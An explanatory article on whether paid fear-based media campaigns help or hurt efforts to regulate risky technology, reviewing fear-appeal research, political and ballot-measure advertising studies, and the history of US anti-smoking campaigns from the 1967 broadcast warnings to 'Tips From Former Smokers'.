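# Do paid mass-media fear campaigns help or hurt efforts to regulate risky technology?

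## How a fear campaign could change the law, and how its effect is measured

A fear campaign is a mass-media campaign that tries to change behaviour or policy by showing people a serious threat. Governments, charities and advocacy groups have run such campaigns about cigarettes, drink-driving, nuclear weapons, nuclear power, genetically modified food and, more recently, advanced AI. A single message in a campaign, such as a television spot or a poster, is called a fear appeal. Most research on fear appeals deals with personal behaviour, such as whether a smoker quits after seeing a diseased lung or whether a student gets a vaccination. Campaigners who want regulation instead need viewers to favour a law, care about it and let a politician know.

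A campaign counts as paid when its sponsor buys the airtime, print space or online placement, and so controls what the message says, who sees it and how often it runs. In the United States, a paid advertisement about a public question, rather than a product or a candidate, is called an issue advertisement. News coverage reaches the same public, but editors decide what to run and reporters usually include the other side. Protesters depend on news coverage to reach anyone who was not there. Lobbyists go straight to legislators and can succeed without the public noticing. In practice these activities overlap, as when a shocking advertisement becomes a news story or a lobbyist brings the resulting poll numbers to a meeting. Some of the best-known cases also don't fully fit the definition of a paid campaign, because broadcasters donated the airtime or because the frightening material was a film.

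### From an advertisement to a law

A fear campaign can change the law through public opinion only if several things happen in order. People must see the message, believe the threat, come to support a rule against it, and rank the issue high enough among their other concerns to act on it. Legislators must then respond with a law, and that law must survive the courts, the industry and the next change of government.

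Reach is the easiest part to buy, but people may ignore the advertisements they see. Belief depends on whether viewers trust the sponsor and on what they have already heard. People who accept the threat may still oppose the rule because they think it will not work, dislike its cost or prefer a different remedy. Policy support is the share of people who tell pollsters they favour a rule. It is a poor guide to salience, which is how important people think the issue is compared with others, so a proposal can have 70% support without changing anyone's vote.

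The later obstacles are political. A campaign that worries an industry may provoke backlash, meaning organised opposition with its own advertisements and lobbyists. If one party adopts the cause, opinion may polarize, with support rising in one camp and falling in the other. This shift is hidden if the national average barely changes. Even a law that passes can lapse, or lose its force when regulators stop enforcing it.

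Effects tend to shrink along such a chain. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review of 54 articles, found stronger effects on attitudes and on how people processed information than on their intentions to get vaccinated. Only one article measured behaviour, and it found that people shown a flipchart about tetanus took up the vaccine at the same rate whether or not the flipchart included a fear appeal.

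To illustrate the scale with invented figures, suppose an advertisement raises support for a rule by 6 percentage points among people who watch it. If 40% of the public see it, overall support rises by 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 points. If two-thirds of that gain fades by the time a bill comes up, 0.8 points remain. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it could not reliably detect this gain. If one in ten of the people still won over writes to a legislator, the campaign has produced letters from 0.08% of the public, or eight people in 10,000.

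In a country with 250 million adults, that last figure comes to 200,000 people, and legislators do notice 200,000 letters. The sponsor can also slow the fading of the effect by buying airtime until the vote. Still, the calculation explains how an advertisement can do well in a test but have no visible effect in the polls, and why salience may matter more to a campaigner than another percentage point of agreement.

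### What fear does to an audience

*Appeal to fear in health care* traces psychologists' doubts about the usefulness of fear to a 1953 experiment by Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach. They identified three defensive reactions to alarming messages: people stop paying attention, turn against the communicator and reject the arguments, or avoid the message by forgetting it or playing down the threat. But later experiments often found that more frightening messages persuaded more people.

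In *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to account for both results. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) explains how the model applies to environmental and technological hazards. A complete fear appeal has four parts. Two describe how severe the threat is and how susceptible the audience is to it. The other two make up the efficacy message: the recommended action works (response efficacy), and the audience is able to take it (self-efficacy).

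The audience then makes two judgements, starting with the threat. If people think it is trivial or won't affect them, they never reach the second judgement, and even good advice won't help. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. In 1988 US health officials said that 80 million households should test for it. The test was cheap and the remedy fairly easy, yet the public hardly responded, because people assumed their own homes had below-average levels and underestimated how serious the gas was.

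If the threat does seem serious and close, people weigh it against their perceived efficacy, meaning their confidence that they can cope. As long as they feel able to cope, they try to control the danger by changing their attitudes, forming intentions and acting. Once the threat outweighs their confidence, which Witte calls the critical point, they try to control their fear instead by avoiding the subject, denying the risk, or deciding that someone is trying to manipulate them. Perceived threat determines how strongly people respond, and perceived efficacy determines whether they try to control the danger or their fear. A scarier message is therefore more persuasive to confident people at every level of threat, but it fails at once with people who see no way out. People in between are increasingly persuaded until they reach the critical point, and then they give up.

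Several technologies that campaigners have wanted to regulate combine high perceived threat with low perceived efficacy, the worst combination in this scheme. Witte, drawing on earlier studies of public risk perception, put fallout from nuclear weapons, reactor accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology in this group. She suggested that people who live beside a reactor may deny that an accident could happen, ignore the plant, or protest angrily. She also cites a poll taken near two French nuclear sites after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, when European governments were reassuring people about their own reactors. On average, 11% of respondents wanted information about the risk of an accident, about 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened, and another 43% wanted information on preventing accidents and on the consequences of exposure.

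The model has to be adapted before it fits a campaign for a law. Witte counts angry protest as a failure because it does not reduce the protester's own exposure, but an organiser who wants a reactor closed would count it as a success. Efficacy also means something different. A smoker can stop smoking, but a citizen who fears a technology has to believe that a law would work, that enough other people will push for it, and that her own letter or vote will matter. It is harder for a thirty-second advert to convince her of any of these than to give a smoker a telephone number for help with quitting.

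The largest test of these ideas is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many earlier studies. It covered 127 articles containing 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. In each study, some participants saw a message depicting more fear and others saw a comparison message. The meta-analysis combined attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one score. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended. This means the average person in the high-fear groups ended up closer to the recommended position than about 61% of people in the comparison groups, where 50% would mean no effect. The gain was modest but reliable on average, although results varied a great deal between studies.

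Fear appeals had roughly twice the effect with efficacy messages (0.43) as without them (0.21). They also worked better when they asked people to do something once (0.43) than when they asked for a habit (0.21), which may be mildly encouraging for campaigns seeking signatures or votes. In 21 samples that allowed a comparison of high with moderate fear, the difference in persuasion was close to zero, though the estimate was imprecise. Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that fear appeals work in nearly all conditions, and they identified none in which the appeals backfire.

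Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok had already reached a much gloomier view, from a much smaller body of evidence, in *Threatening communication* (2013). They argued that most of the literature cannot answer the question, and accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured what people did, not what they said they would do. Six studies qualified. In these, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (by 0.31 standard deviations), so frightening people who felt helpless had no measurable effect. Efficacy also changed behaviour only when threat was high (by 0.71 standard deviations).

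The main question is which studies should count. Six studies are a weak basis for a general law, but an average across 248 samples can hide the pattern that Peters and his colleagues were looking for, and some experiments in the larger database do show it. In one smoking experiment, with groups of 277 and 278 participants, the fear appeal had no effect on intentions when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81). A few small experiments found clearly negative effects at low efficacy. An earlier meta-analysis by Witte and Mike Allen, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), found a similar pattern. Strong fear produced the most behaviour change when combined with a high-efficacy message and the most defensiveness when combined with a low-efficacy one.

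The two camps disagree about whether fear alone does a little good or none, but they agree that it does more when people can see a way to avert the danger. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, distinguish a message with no efficacy information from one that casts doubt on the remedy or on people's ability to carry it out. An advertisement that leaves out the solution is the first kind, while one that describes a catastrophe as practically unstoppable is the second and, on Witte's account, should do worse.

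How much of this carries over to regulation is uncertain. Only 13 of the 248 samples concerned the environment or society, against 202 about health. All the studies were experiments, and Tannenbaum and colleagues note that real campaigns might produce different results. Participants in an experiment look at the message because a researcher shows it to them, but viewers at home may not watch it.

### When the audience moves the other way

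A campaign can shift people, on balance, away from what it recommends, which is called a boomerang effect. One possible cause is what psychologists call reactance, in which people who feel pushed resist in order to assert their freedom. In the best-documented case of a large campaign that may have had a boomerang effect, the cause was probably something else.

Between 1998 and 2004 the US government spent nearly $1 billion on the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, which aimed to keep 9- to 18-year-olds away from illegal drugs. Only some of its advertisements warned of the harm drugs do. Others taught young people how to refuse drugs or praised the alternatives, so the campaign included a good deal of the efficacy material that fear-appeal theorists recommend. In late 2002 its managers put more emphasis on the negative consequences of marijuana.

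*Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths* (Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2008) reported the main results of an evaluation that Congress had required. Interviewers visited a nationally representative sample of young people at home in four rounds between September 1999 and June 2004, speaking to 8,117 in the first round and 5,126 in the last. They measured exposure by playing recent advertisements on a laptop and asking each person whether they remembered them. The analysis focused on young people who had not yet used marijuana, and adjusted for a wide range of other differences between those who recalled many advertisements and those who recalled few.

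*The Best Laid Plans* (Hornik and Jacobsohn, 2009), a summary of the findings, reports that more than 94% of respondents recalled at least one anti-drug message a month, with a median of two or three a week, but marijuana use stayed level from 2000 to 2004. Most analyses found no effect, and the exceptions associated more exposure with worse outcomes. Among young people who had seen fewer than 4 advertisements a month, 82.3% said at the next interview that they definitely intended to avoid marijuana, compared with 78.4% of those who had seen 12 or more. Heavier exposure in the third round of interviews was also associated with slightly more first-time use by the fourth.

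Hornik and Jacobsohn doubt that the campaign added much to what children already heard at school and at home. They suggest that the boomerang could arise without resentment, because repeated advertisements against marijuana imply that its use is common. A teenager who concludes that everyone else is smoking it becomes more likely to consider it. Any campaign that emphasizes how common a dangerous practice has become runs the same risk.

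The evidence that the campaign did harm is weaker than the evidence that it didn't work. The link with first-time use only just reached statistical significance, and because viewers weren't randomly assigned to see the advertisements, unmeasured differences between heavy and light viewers could explain it. Drug Policy Facts' *No Significant Effects from Exposure to Federal Antidrug Media Campaign* quotes a report by the US Congress's auditors on the same evaluation. For the whole period, the auditors describe higher rates of first use only in certain subgroups, such as girls and the youngest teenagers, and no effect on whether existing users quit.

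*Health education interventions to reduce cannabis and tobacco smoking-related harms*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 2,993 adolescents in which rating the campaign's advertisements well was associated with less cannabis use later, but only among those who already used it. This is weak evidence of the advertisements' effect, because teenagers who like an anti-drug advertisement may already be thinking of giving up.

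### How far advertising moves political opinion

The anti-drug campaign sought to change private conduct. The closest evidence on political judgements comes from election advertising, where researchers can randomise who sees which advertisements. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) report experiments from 29 separate weeks of the 2016 US presidential campaign. Each week, a representative sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans watched either one or two current campaign advertisements or a car insurance commercial, then answered a short survey. In all, the researchers tested 49 advertisements in 59 experiments on 34,000 people.

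On average, an advertisement moved viewers' opinion of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, as if one viewer in twenty had shifted by one point. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. There was little sign that these averages hid large effects on some people that cancelled out against others. Attacks worked about as well as praise, and advertisements from outside groups did no better than the candidates' own. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally.

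Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) got a similar result in a field experiment. They placed advertisements that received more than 1.1 million impressions and compared the Democratic vote share across precincts. The effect was small, and they note that earlier studies found that such effects fade quickly.

These results are a sensible starting point for predicting the effect of a fear campaign. But the 2016 experiments measured the effect of one more advertisement in a contest where hundreds of thousands had already aired. They don't show whether effects accumulate, and if they do, a whole campaign could matter much more than any single advertisement.

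The other reservation is that nearly everyone had a view of the 2016 nominees, while many people have no view of an unfamiliar technology and might be easier to persuade. Experiments with messages about AI can test this directly. The election data offer only limited support for it. Advertisements did not work better during the primaries, when voters knew less about the candidates. The estimated effects were, if anything, smaller then, but they were imprecise.

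A shift of 0.7 points can decide a close election, but it matters less in lawmaking. No set level of public support makes a legislature pass a rule, and a rule that already has majority support gains little from slightly more.

### Money and ballot measures

Ballot measures do have a threshold, the share of the vote needed to pass. In California and a number of other US states, citizens can collect signatures to put a proposed law to a popular vote. These votes bypass the legislature and give researchers hundreds of cases in which both the spending and the result are on record. For a long time, those cases seemed to show that money for a "no" vote worked and money for a "yes" vote was largely wasted. *The Effectiveness of Money in Ballot Measure Campaigns* (Stratmann 2005) describes this literature and cites the political scientist Elisabeth Gerber, who found too little evidence to support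 the charge that rich interest groups buy laws at the ballot box. If that pattern held, campaigners seeking new regulation would be at a disadvantage, because an industry usually needs only a "no" vote.

Stratmann (2006), in *Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition*, pointed out that comparing "yes" spending with results is misleading because groups spend strategically. Sponsors of a measure that is likely to pass easily can save their money, while sponsors of one in trouble spend heavily. Big spenders therefore lose often, even if every dollar helped them.

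de Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser (2010), in *Financing Direct Democracy*, worked through the problem with all 329 propositions on the California ballot from 1976 to 2004. When they treated spending as if someone had assigned it at random, they reproduced the old result. An extra $1 million against a measure cut its chance of passing by 4.1%, and an extra $1 million in favour did next to nothing. They then made three changes. They set aside the 192 measures that the legislature itself had placed on the ballot, which attracted little money and passed 70% of the time, and kept the 137 citizen-qualified ones, of which 43% passed. They allowed for diminishing returns, since the sixty-seventh million dollars cannot buy as much as the second. And they used a statistical technique, instrumental variables, that isolates the part of spending which does not simply reflect a measure's prospects.

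The asymmetry then largely disappeared. An extra $100,000 in favour of an initiative raised its predicted chance of passing by 1.43%, and the same sum against it lowered the chance by 1.90%. Polls taken during some of the campaigns also shifted with each side's spending. The technique assumes that the factors used to predict spending affect the vote only through the money. Nobody can fully check this, but the older finding rested on a worse assumption.

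An experiment on California's Proposition 2 of 2008, a farm animal welfare measure, offers a little support of a different kind. According to the summary in Faunalytics' *Media Advertising And Ballot Initiatives*, advertisements for the measure raised what people would pay for cage-free eggs by more than opposing advertisements lowered it. What people would pay for eggs doesn't necessarily show how they would vote.

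Who spends may matter as well as how much. De Figueiredo and colleagues note that Gerber's doubts applied mainly to businesses seeking a narrow benefit, and citizen groups' spending appeared to have more effect. When Gerber surveyed 156 interest groups active in these contests, many said they backed measures less to make law directly than to signal to the legislature, draw attention to their agenda or respond to their members. A measure that loses at the polls can therefore still achieve some of its sponsors' aims, which a table of wins and losses will not show.

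### Why cause is hard to establish

The bias found in the ballot research could affect every historical case, but with fear campaigns it probably runs in the opposite direction. In ballot measures, weak causes attract money, so the advertising looks useless. Fear campaigns tend to start when concern is already rising. An accident or an alarming scientific report prompts donors to give, while journalists write more stories and legislators schedule hearings. If a law follows two years later, a simple before-and-after comparison attributes the accident's effect to the advertisements. There is no otherwise identical country without the advertising to compare against. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* makes the same complaint about elections, where no candidate will stop advertising just to provide a control group.

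Researchers can use three methods to measure a campaign's effect, each with limits. Randomised survey experiments best isolate the effect on belief and support, and they have become routine. Hewitt and colleagues (2024), for example, analysed tests that one firm, Swayable, had run on real campaign advertisements, covering every US Senate race rated a toss-up in 2020 and 2022. Such tests usually measure opinion within minutes of viewing, among people who had agreed to watch. A field experiment, in which some districts get the advertisements and others do not, can measure the effect on people paying only their usual attention and track it as it fades, but it needs a willing sponsor and a very large sample to detect a shift of a percentage point or less. Surveys that question the same people repeatedly, like the anti-drug evaluation, can show whether exposure came before a change of mind, but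 they cannot rule out that something else, such as worried parents, caused both.

Asking viewers how persuasive they found an advertisement is even cheaper, but the answers are more likely to mislead. *Avoiding the Boomerang* reports how 3,608 school students rated the effectiveness of 30 anti-drug announcements before the anti-drug campaign went national. Such ratings can weed out advertisements that an audience finds ridiculous, but a teenager can rate an advertisement as convincing without changing their behavior.

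These methods are little use for studying the later links, from opinion to a law that lasts, because researchers can't randomise legislation. They have to rely on historical evidence about whether opinion moved before or after the campaign, what reasons legislators gave at the time, and whether places without a campaign passed the same law.

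## Anti-smoking advertisements on American television, 1967 to 1971

From July 1967 until the end of 1970, American television and radio stations regularly broadcast warnings about smoking. Congress then took cigarette commercials off the air, and most of the warnings disappeared with them. The warnings came before the ban, but they were not a paid campaign, because a regulator had required stations to donate the airtime.

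### How the warnings got on the air

In December 1966 a private citizen, John Banzhaf, wrote to WCBS-TV in New York about its cigarette commercials. He said they presented smoking as manly and part of a rich, full life, and asked for free airtime for the other side. He relied on the Fairness Doctrine, which the U.S. Supreme Court later summarised as requiring broadcasters to discuss public issues and give each side fair coverage. The station replied that its news programmes and five American Cancer Society announcements had already covered the health question, and it doubted that the doctrine applied to product advertising.

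Banzhaf complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations, and in June 1967 it ruled in his favour. In its full opinion, *Applicability of the Fairness Doctrine to Cigarette Advertising* (1967), the FCC told stations that ran cigarette commercials to devote a significant amount of time each week to the health hazard. It refused Banzhaf's request for roughly as much time as the commercials received, and let each station decide the amount. It limited the ruling to cigarettes because government reports had found their normal use dangerous. Broadcasters and tobacco companies challenged the ruling and lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Banzhaf v. Federal Communications Commission* (1968). By then the FCC had decided that stations did not have to give the companies free time to answer the warnings.

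Three health charities (the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Lung Association) and the US Public Health Service produced the anti-smoking messages. *The Effects of Government Regulation on Teenage Smoking* (Lewit, Coate and Grossman, 1981) describes them as stressing the health hazards of smoking. The three national networks carried 1,300 of them in 1968 and 1,560 in 1970. The 1970 airtime had a market value of $75 million, about a third of the value of the cigarette commercials.

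The number of warnings a viewer saw depended on the station and the hour. KRON-TV in San Francisco ran 2,739 cigarette commercials and 1,024 warnings in about a year, or 2.7 to one. But Banzhaf counted 43 commercials and only two warnings in prime time over five days in November 1968, according to the FCC's *Complaint Against Chronicle Publishing Co* (1969). A two-week FCC survey of WNBC-TV in New York found 8.1 commercials for every warning in prime time. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson cited that figure in his dissent from the FCC's *Petition to Revoke the License of National Broadcasting Co., Inc* (1969), in which the majority asked the station to do better but imposed no penalty. Another FCC dissent reported 63 commercials and no warnings in prime time at WNEW-TV over 19 days.

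The FCC would not set a ratio of anti-smoking messages to cigarette commercials, partly because it did not want to drive the commercials off the air while Congress still allowed them. A paying sponsor could have bought evening slots, but the charities had to take whatever times the stations offered, so their campaign was probably weaker than its total airtime suggests.

### What happened to smoking while they ran

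Cigarette consumption per head fell in each year of the warnings. *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment*, a chapter of the US Surgeon General's 1989 report, reviews estimates of how much of the fall the warnings caused. The economist J. L. Hamilton published one of the earliest and largest estimates in 1972. He calculated that the warnings cut consumption by 531 cigarettes per head a year, while cigarette commercials raised it by only 95. The highest estimates put the effect of the warnings at about 14% of consumption. Other studies found a small effect, and at least one found no separate effect.

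Hamilton's two figures may compare the effect of a little more advertising in a saturated market with the effect of a new message. National advertising for an established product is heavy every year and varies little, so studies that use annual national totals are likely to find that it makes no difference, according to *Studying the Effects of Alcohol Advertising on Consumption*. The warnings, however, went from a handful to more than a thousand a year on the networks. This could explain why a warning seems many times as powerful as a commercial in Hamilton's figures, especially as there were fewer warnings. The figures are therefore weak evidence of what decades of commercials had done.

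Warner (1977), in *The effects of the anti smoking campaign on cigarette consumption*, estimated what had driven demand before 1964, when the Surgeon General first reported that smoking was dangerous, and projected consumption forward as if the bad publicity had never started. Major events such as that report lowered consumption by 4 to 5%, but only briefly. Warner estimated that the cumulative effect was much larger, and that consumption in 1975 would have been 20 to 30% higher without the publicity and the policies that accompanied it. This estimate covers everything that happened after 1964, so the television warnings can account for only part of it.

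All these studies rely on a single national series of consumption figures, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the warnings. The warnings reached the whole country at once, leaving no region without them for comparison, and they lasted only three and a half years. Over the same period, newspapers were still covering the health scare, packets carried a warning label, the government began measuring tar and nicotine, and the real price of cigarettes rose every year. Most of the studies represented the warnings with an on/off variable, which would also pick up the effects of anything else that changed in those years. One team of economists studied the same period and attributed the whole decline to a delayed reaction to the 1964 report.

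Lewit and colleagues avoided part of this problem by studying individuals. They used a federal health survey of 12- to 17-year-olds that ran from March 1966 to March 1970, so about a third of the 5,308 teenagers in their analysis had answered before the warnings began. After adjusting for cigarette prices, family income, parents' schooling and other factors, they found that the proportion who smoked was 3.0 percentage points lower during the warnings, a drop of about a fifth from the earlier rate of 14.6%. The drop was 5.2 points in the first year, 2.1 in the second and 2.6 in the third, but the last two estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

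Lewit and colleagues' best evidence that television was responsible comes from viewing habits. Each extra hour of viewing was associated with a 1.1-point higher chance of smoking before the warnings, but only a 0.3-point higher chance while they ran. This drop would be expected if the warnings offset most of the commercials' influence, although heavy and light viewers may differ in other ways, as in the anti-drug evaluation. The results were less consistent when the researchers estimated how many warnings each teenager had seen.

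The survey was also too short to separate the effect of the warnings from any underlying trend. Lewit and colleagues thought that teenage smoking was already rising, which would make their estimates too low. In other national surveys, it rose from 11.5% in 1968 to 15.2% in 1970, and supporters of an advertising ban took this as proof that the warnings had failed with the young. But the warnings were already running in 1968, so those surveys have no figure from before the warnings to compare with. The warnings probably reduced smoking, mostly in their first year, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

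### Why the companies accepted a ban

Congress had to revisit cigarette advertising in 1969, whatever the warnings had achieved, because the advertising provisions of its 1965 law expired on 1 July that year. The law put a health warning on cigarette packets but barred regulators from requiring one in advertisements. *Compromise or Capitulation* argues that the tobacco companies were the real winners in 1965, since the law blocked state and local controls on advertising and the label helped them defend themselves against lawsuits.

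In February 1969 the FCC announced that, unless Congress objected, it planned to ban cigarette commercials from radio and television. In *Amendment of Part 73 of the Federal Communications Commission Rules* (1969), it relied mainly on new medical evidence on lung cancer, emphysema and heart disease, and concluded that stations could not promote cigarettes and still serve the public interest. It also noted that broadcasting took more than three-quarters of the industry's advertising money, $244.4 million in 1967, and that children and teenagers accounted for 23% of the viewings of televised cigarette advertisements. The FCC praised the anti-smoking warnings but held that no balance between warnings and commercials could settle the matter.

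That July the industry's spokesman, Joseph Cullman, offered the Senate a voluntary withdrawal from broadcasting by September 1970. He asked in return for an exemption from antitrust law, because competitors who agree to stop advertising together may be colluding. Doron argued in *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* (1979) that the companies had good commercial reasons for this offer. They advertised mostly to take customers from one another, so any company that stopped alone would lose customers, but all would save money if everyone stopped. The anti-smoking warnings, by contrast, shrank the whole market. Stations owed free time to these warnings only if they ran cigarette commercials, so ending the commercials would end the obligation.

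As early as 1968, the brokerage Smith, Barney and Company predicted that a ban would raise the companies' earnings. It estimated that if a ban had applied that year, earnings per share would have been roughly 25% higher at R. J. Reynolds and over 60% higher at Liggett and Myers and at Lorillard.

In the spring of 1970, Congress passed the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act, which banned cigarette commercials on television and radio from 2 January 1971. Broadcasters stood to lose more than the tobacco companies, since cigarettes had supplied about 8% of television's advertising revenue in 1967. They had proposed phasing out the commercials over four years, but the tobacco industry rejected this as too slow. Some broadcasters then challenged the Act on free-speech grounds and lost in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* (1971), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

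### After the commercials stopped

Stations could still run anti-smoking warnings after the ban, but the warnings now had to compete with other good causes for free airtime. The number aired fell by almost 80% from its 1969 level, and many of the remaining warnings ran when young people were unlikely to be watching.

Smoking did not fall as the ban's supporters had hoped. Doron reports that total cigarette sales rose by an average of 2.5% a year over the next five years, and compares this with a decline of 2.6% a year during the warnings. The comparison exaggerates the change, because the earlier figure is for consumption per head and the later one is for total sales in a growing population. The largest annual rise, 4.4%, came in 1973, when the real price of cigarettes had begun to fall. Consumption per adult started to decline again after that year. The teenage smoking rate dipped to 14.4%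 in 1972 and was back at 15.6% by 1974.

Economists disagree about whether the ban on cigarette commercials caused the increase in smoking that followed. Hamilton's figures imply that it raised consumption, because it also removed the anti-smoking advertisements, which had reduced smoking more than the commercials had increased it. Lewit and colleagues calculated that losing both should have lowered teenage smoking by about 0.6 points, and attributed the actual increase to cheaper cigarettes. Later work reviewed in the Surgeon General's report found no support for the claim that the ban backfired. Studies of broadcast bans abroad, especially Britain's, often found a small drop in smoking that wore off within two to five years.

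### Did the warnings produce the ban, or did the ban rescue the industry?

There is little evidence that the warnings changed the law by persuading the public. The messages were about the dangers of smoking rather than any bill, and none of the studies measured whether viewers came to favour a ban. The debate took place when it did because the 1965 law was expiring. Senator Frank Moss, who supported the ban, said its main aim was to protect young people from the lure of the commercials. Doron counted no more than forty members in the anti-cigarette bloc in the House of Representatives at any time, far too few to pass anything the industry was determined to stop.

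The warnings may have mattered more through their effect on the companies. If they were driving away customers, they gave the industry a reason to accept a law that it would otherwise have fought. Cullman's offer fits this account, and so does his preference for an earlier date than the one Congress chose. But he made the offer in the month that the industry's protection expired, five months after the FCC had threatened to impose a ban, and the threat alone might have been enough. The effects of the two pressures can't be separated. Both began with regulators, since the FCC's 1967 ruling created the campaign.

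The idea that the ban rescued the industry is partly right, since the companies had reason to expect a gain and did escape most of the warnings. Doron argues that they deliberately captured the regulation. But the FCC's own proposal would also have ended the free airtime for warnings, because it would have left no cigarette commercials to answer. It is also unclear how much the companies gained by escaping the warnings if the effect on teenagers was already fading by 1969. The industry's advertising spending fell in 1971, but by the mid-1970s it had passed its earlier level even after inflation, as the companies moved their money into print and other promotion.

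A law can help the tobacco industry and still reduce smoking. Tremblay and Tremblay, in *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking*, argue that restricting advertising weakens competition between brands, which lets companies raise prices, and that people smoke less as a result. If so, the industry's profits are poor evidence that the ban failed.

The warnings were vulnerable because their airtime depended on the commercials they were meant to counter. By 1979 the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates advertising, was reportedly considering a fund, supported by the tobacco industry, that would avoid this problem by paying for anti-smoking advertisements.

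## Tobacco campaigns since 1990

After the donated warnings disappeared, the United States went almost thirty years without a sustained national advertising campaign against smoking. State governments began buying airtime, usually with money from cigarette taxes. Minnesota started in the mid-1980s with a programme costing about $1.6 million a year, and California followed in 1990, spending about nine times as much on advertising alone. Unlike the charities of the late 1960s, these sponsors could choose when their advertisements ran. But they mostly wanted to get people to quit smoking or never start, so researchers have studied the campaigns' effect on smoking far more closely than their effect on the law.

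### California's attack on the industry

California funded its tobacco campaign through Proposition 99, a 1988 ballot measure that raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and reserved 20% of the revenue for programmes to reduce smoking. The National Cancer Institute's *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Influence Tobacco Control Media Interventions*, a chapter of a 2008 monograph, reports a media budget of $14.3 million for 1990–91 and 113 advertisements in the first year.

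The first of them, "Industry Spokesman", aired in April 1990. In a smoke-filled boardroom, a tobacco executive tells his colleagues that 2,000 Americans stop smoking every day and another 1,110 die, so the business needs 3,000 new volunteers a day. "We're not in this for our health," he concludes. The advertisement showed no diseased lungs. Paul Keye, who ran the advertising agency, said his team had not set out to attack the tobacco companies but kept finding the companies' arguments in every topic it researched. Many of the other advertisements dealt with secondhand smoke and were aimed at nonsmokers as well as smokers. Advice on quitting was only a small part of the campaign.

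By January 1992, a University of California survey had found that the proportion of adults who smoked was 17% lower than before Proposition 99. The cigarette tax had also gone up, and higher prices would have persuaded some people to quit without any advertising. Massachusetts provides better evidence because researchers could compare it with other states. It raised its tax by 25 cents and launched a campaign in 1993, after which cigarette consumption per head fell by more than 4% a year, compared with less than 1% a year elsewhere outside California. Even there, the tax increase, the advertisements and new programmes in schools and workplaces all began at about the same time.

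California's governor cut back and softened the campaign in the early 1990s, and the decline in smoking slowed after 1994. According to estimates cited by the National Cancer Institute, Californians smoked 840 million more packs between 1994 and 1998 than they would have if the programme had stayed as effective as before, and 15,000 more of them died of heart disease. But inflation was eroding the cigarette tax over the same years, which could account for part of the slowdown.

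### "truth", in Florida and nationwide

In August 1997 the tobacco companies settled Florida's lawsuit over the cost of treating sick smokers, and agreed to pay $200 million for a two-year programme to reduce smoking among under-18s. Teenagers helped to design the programme's advertisements. They told the agency that they wanted facts and did not want tobacco marketing to manipulate them. The advertising campaign, called "truth", began in April 1998 with the slogan "Their brand is lies. Our brand is truth." In some advertisements, callers put embarrassing questions to industry spokespeople over the telephone.

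Smoking among Florida's middle school pupils fell from 18.5% in 1998 to 15.0% in 1999 and 11.1% in 2000. Among high school students, it fell from 27.4% to 25.2% and then to 22.6%. Teenage smoking was also falling across the country, so the state's campaign can't explain the whole drop. In *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use*, Dietz, Westphal and colleagues (2010) tracked smoking after the state dismantled the campaign, using telephone surveys of about 1,800 young people each. Smoking was still falling in 2004, but by 2006 it had risen significantly among those aged 16 or over. Because this rise took several years to appear, it is only modest evidence that losing the advertisements increased smoking.

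In November 1998 the tobacco companies settled with 46 more states. This Master Settlement Agreement created the American Legacy Foundation, later renamed Truth Initiative, with $250 million over ten years and another $1.45 billion over five years for public education. The foundation expanded the "truth" campaign nationwide in 2000.

Farrelly and colleagues published the best-known evaluation of the "truth" campaign in 2005. They used an annual survey of about 50,000 students in the eighth, tenth and twelfth grades, from 1997 to 2002, to check whether smoking fell further in television markets that received far more of the campaign's advertising. Nationally, the proportion of students who smoked fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002, and the researchers attributed 22% of this decline, or about 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign. Events that affected the whole country equally cannot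 explain differences between markets, but the estimate could still be wrong if the markets with heavy advertising differed in some other way that the analysis missed.

Later findings are less consistent. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* found no evidence, in national data from 2002 to 2017, that students exposed to "truth" or state advertisements in twelfth grade were less likely to take up smoking by 19 or 20. The effect on teenagers may wear off, or television campaigns may have become less effective as young people moved to social media. Truth Initiative, which runs the "truth" campaign, cites an estimate in *truth campaign linked with decreased smoking* that it kept more than 300,000 young people from becoming smokers in 2015–16. The campaign has since campaigned against vaping, with advertisements about its effects on mental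 health, but Hair, Kreslake and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing e-cigarette use among youth and young adults*, note that there is little evidence on whether campaigns can reduce e-cigarette use.

### "Tips From Former Smokers"

In 2012 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, began "Tips From Former Smokers", the first national anti-smoking campaign with federal funding. It fits the definition of a fear campaign better than the other tobacco campaigns do. One advertisement showed a man with a hole in his throat where his voice box had been, and another showed a woman who had lost her teeth and jaw to oral cancer. A third featured a woman and ended with a black screen stating that she died two days after filming. The advertisements also gave the number of a free quitline that offered coaching and, in many states, nicotine patches or gum. The campaign's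 usual budget was $65 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Efforts to help smokers quit stall under Trump* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report.

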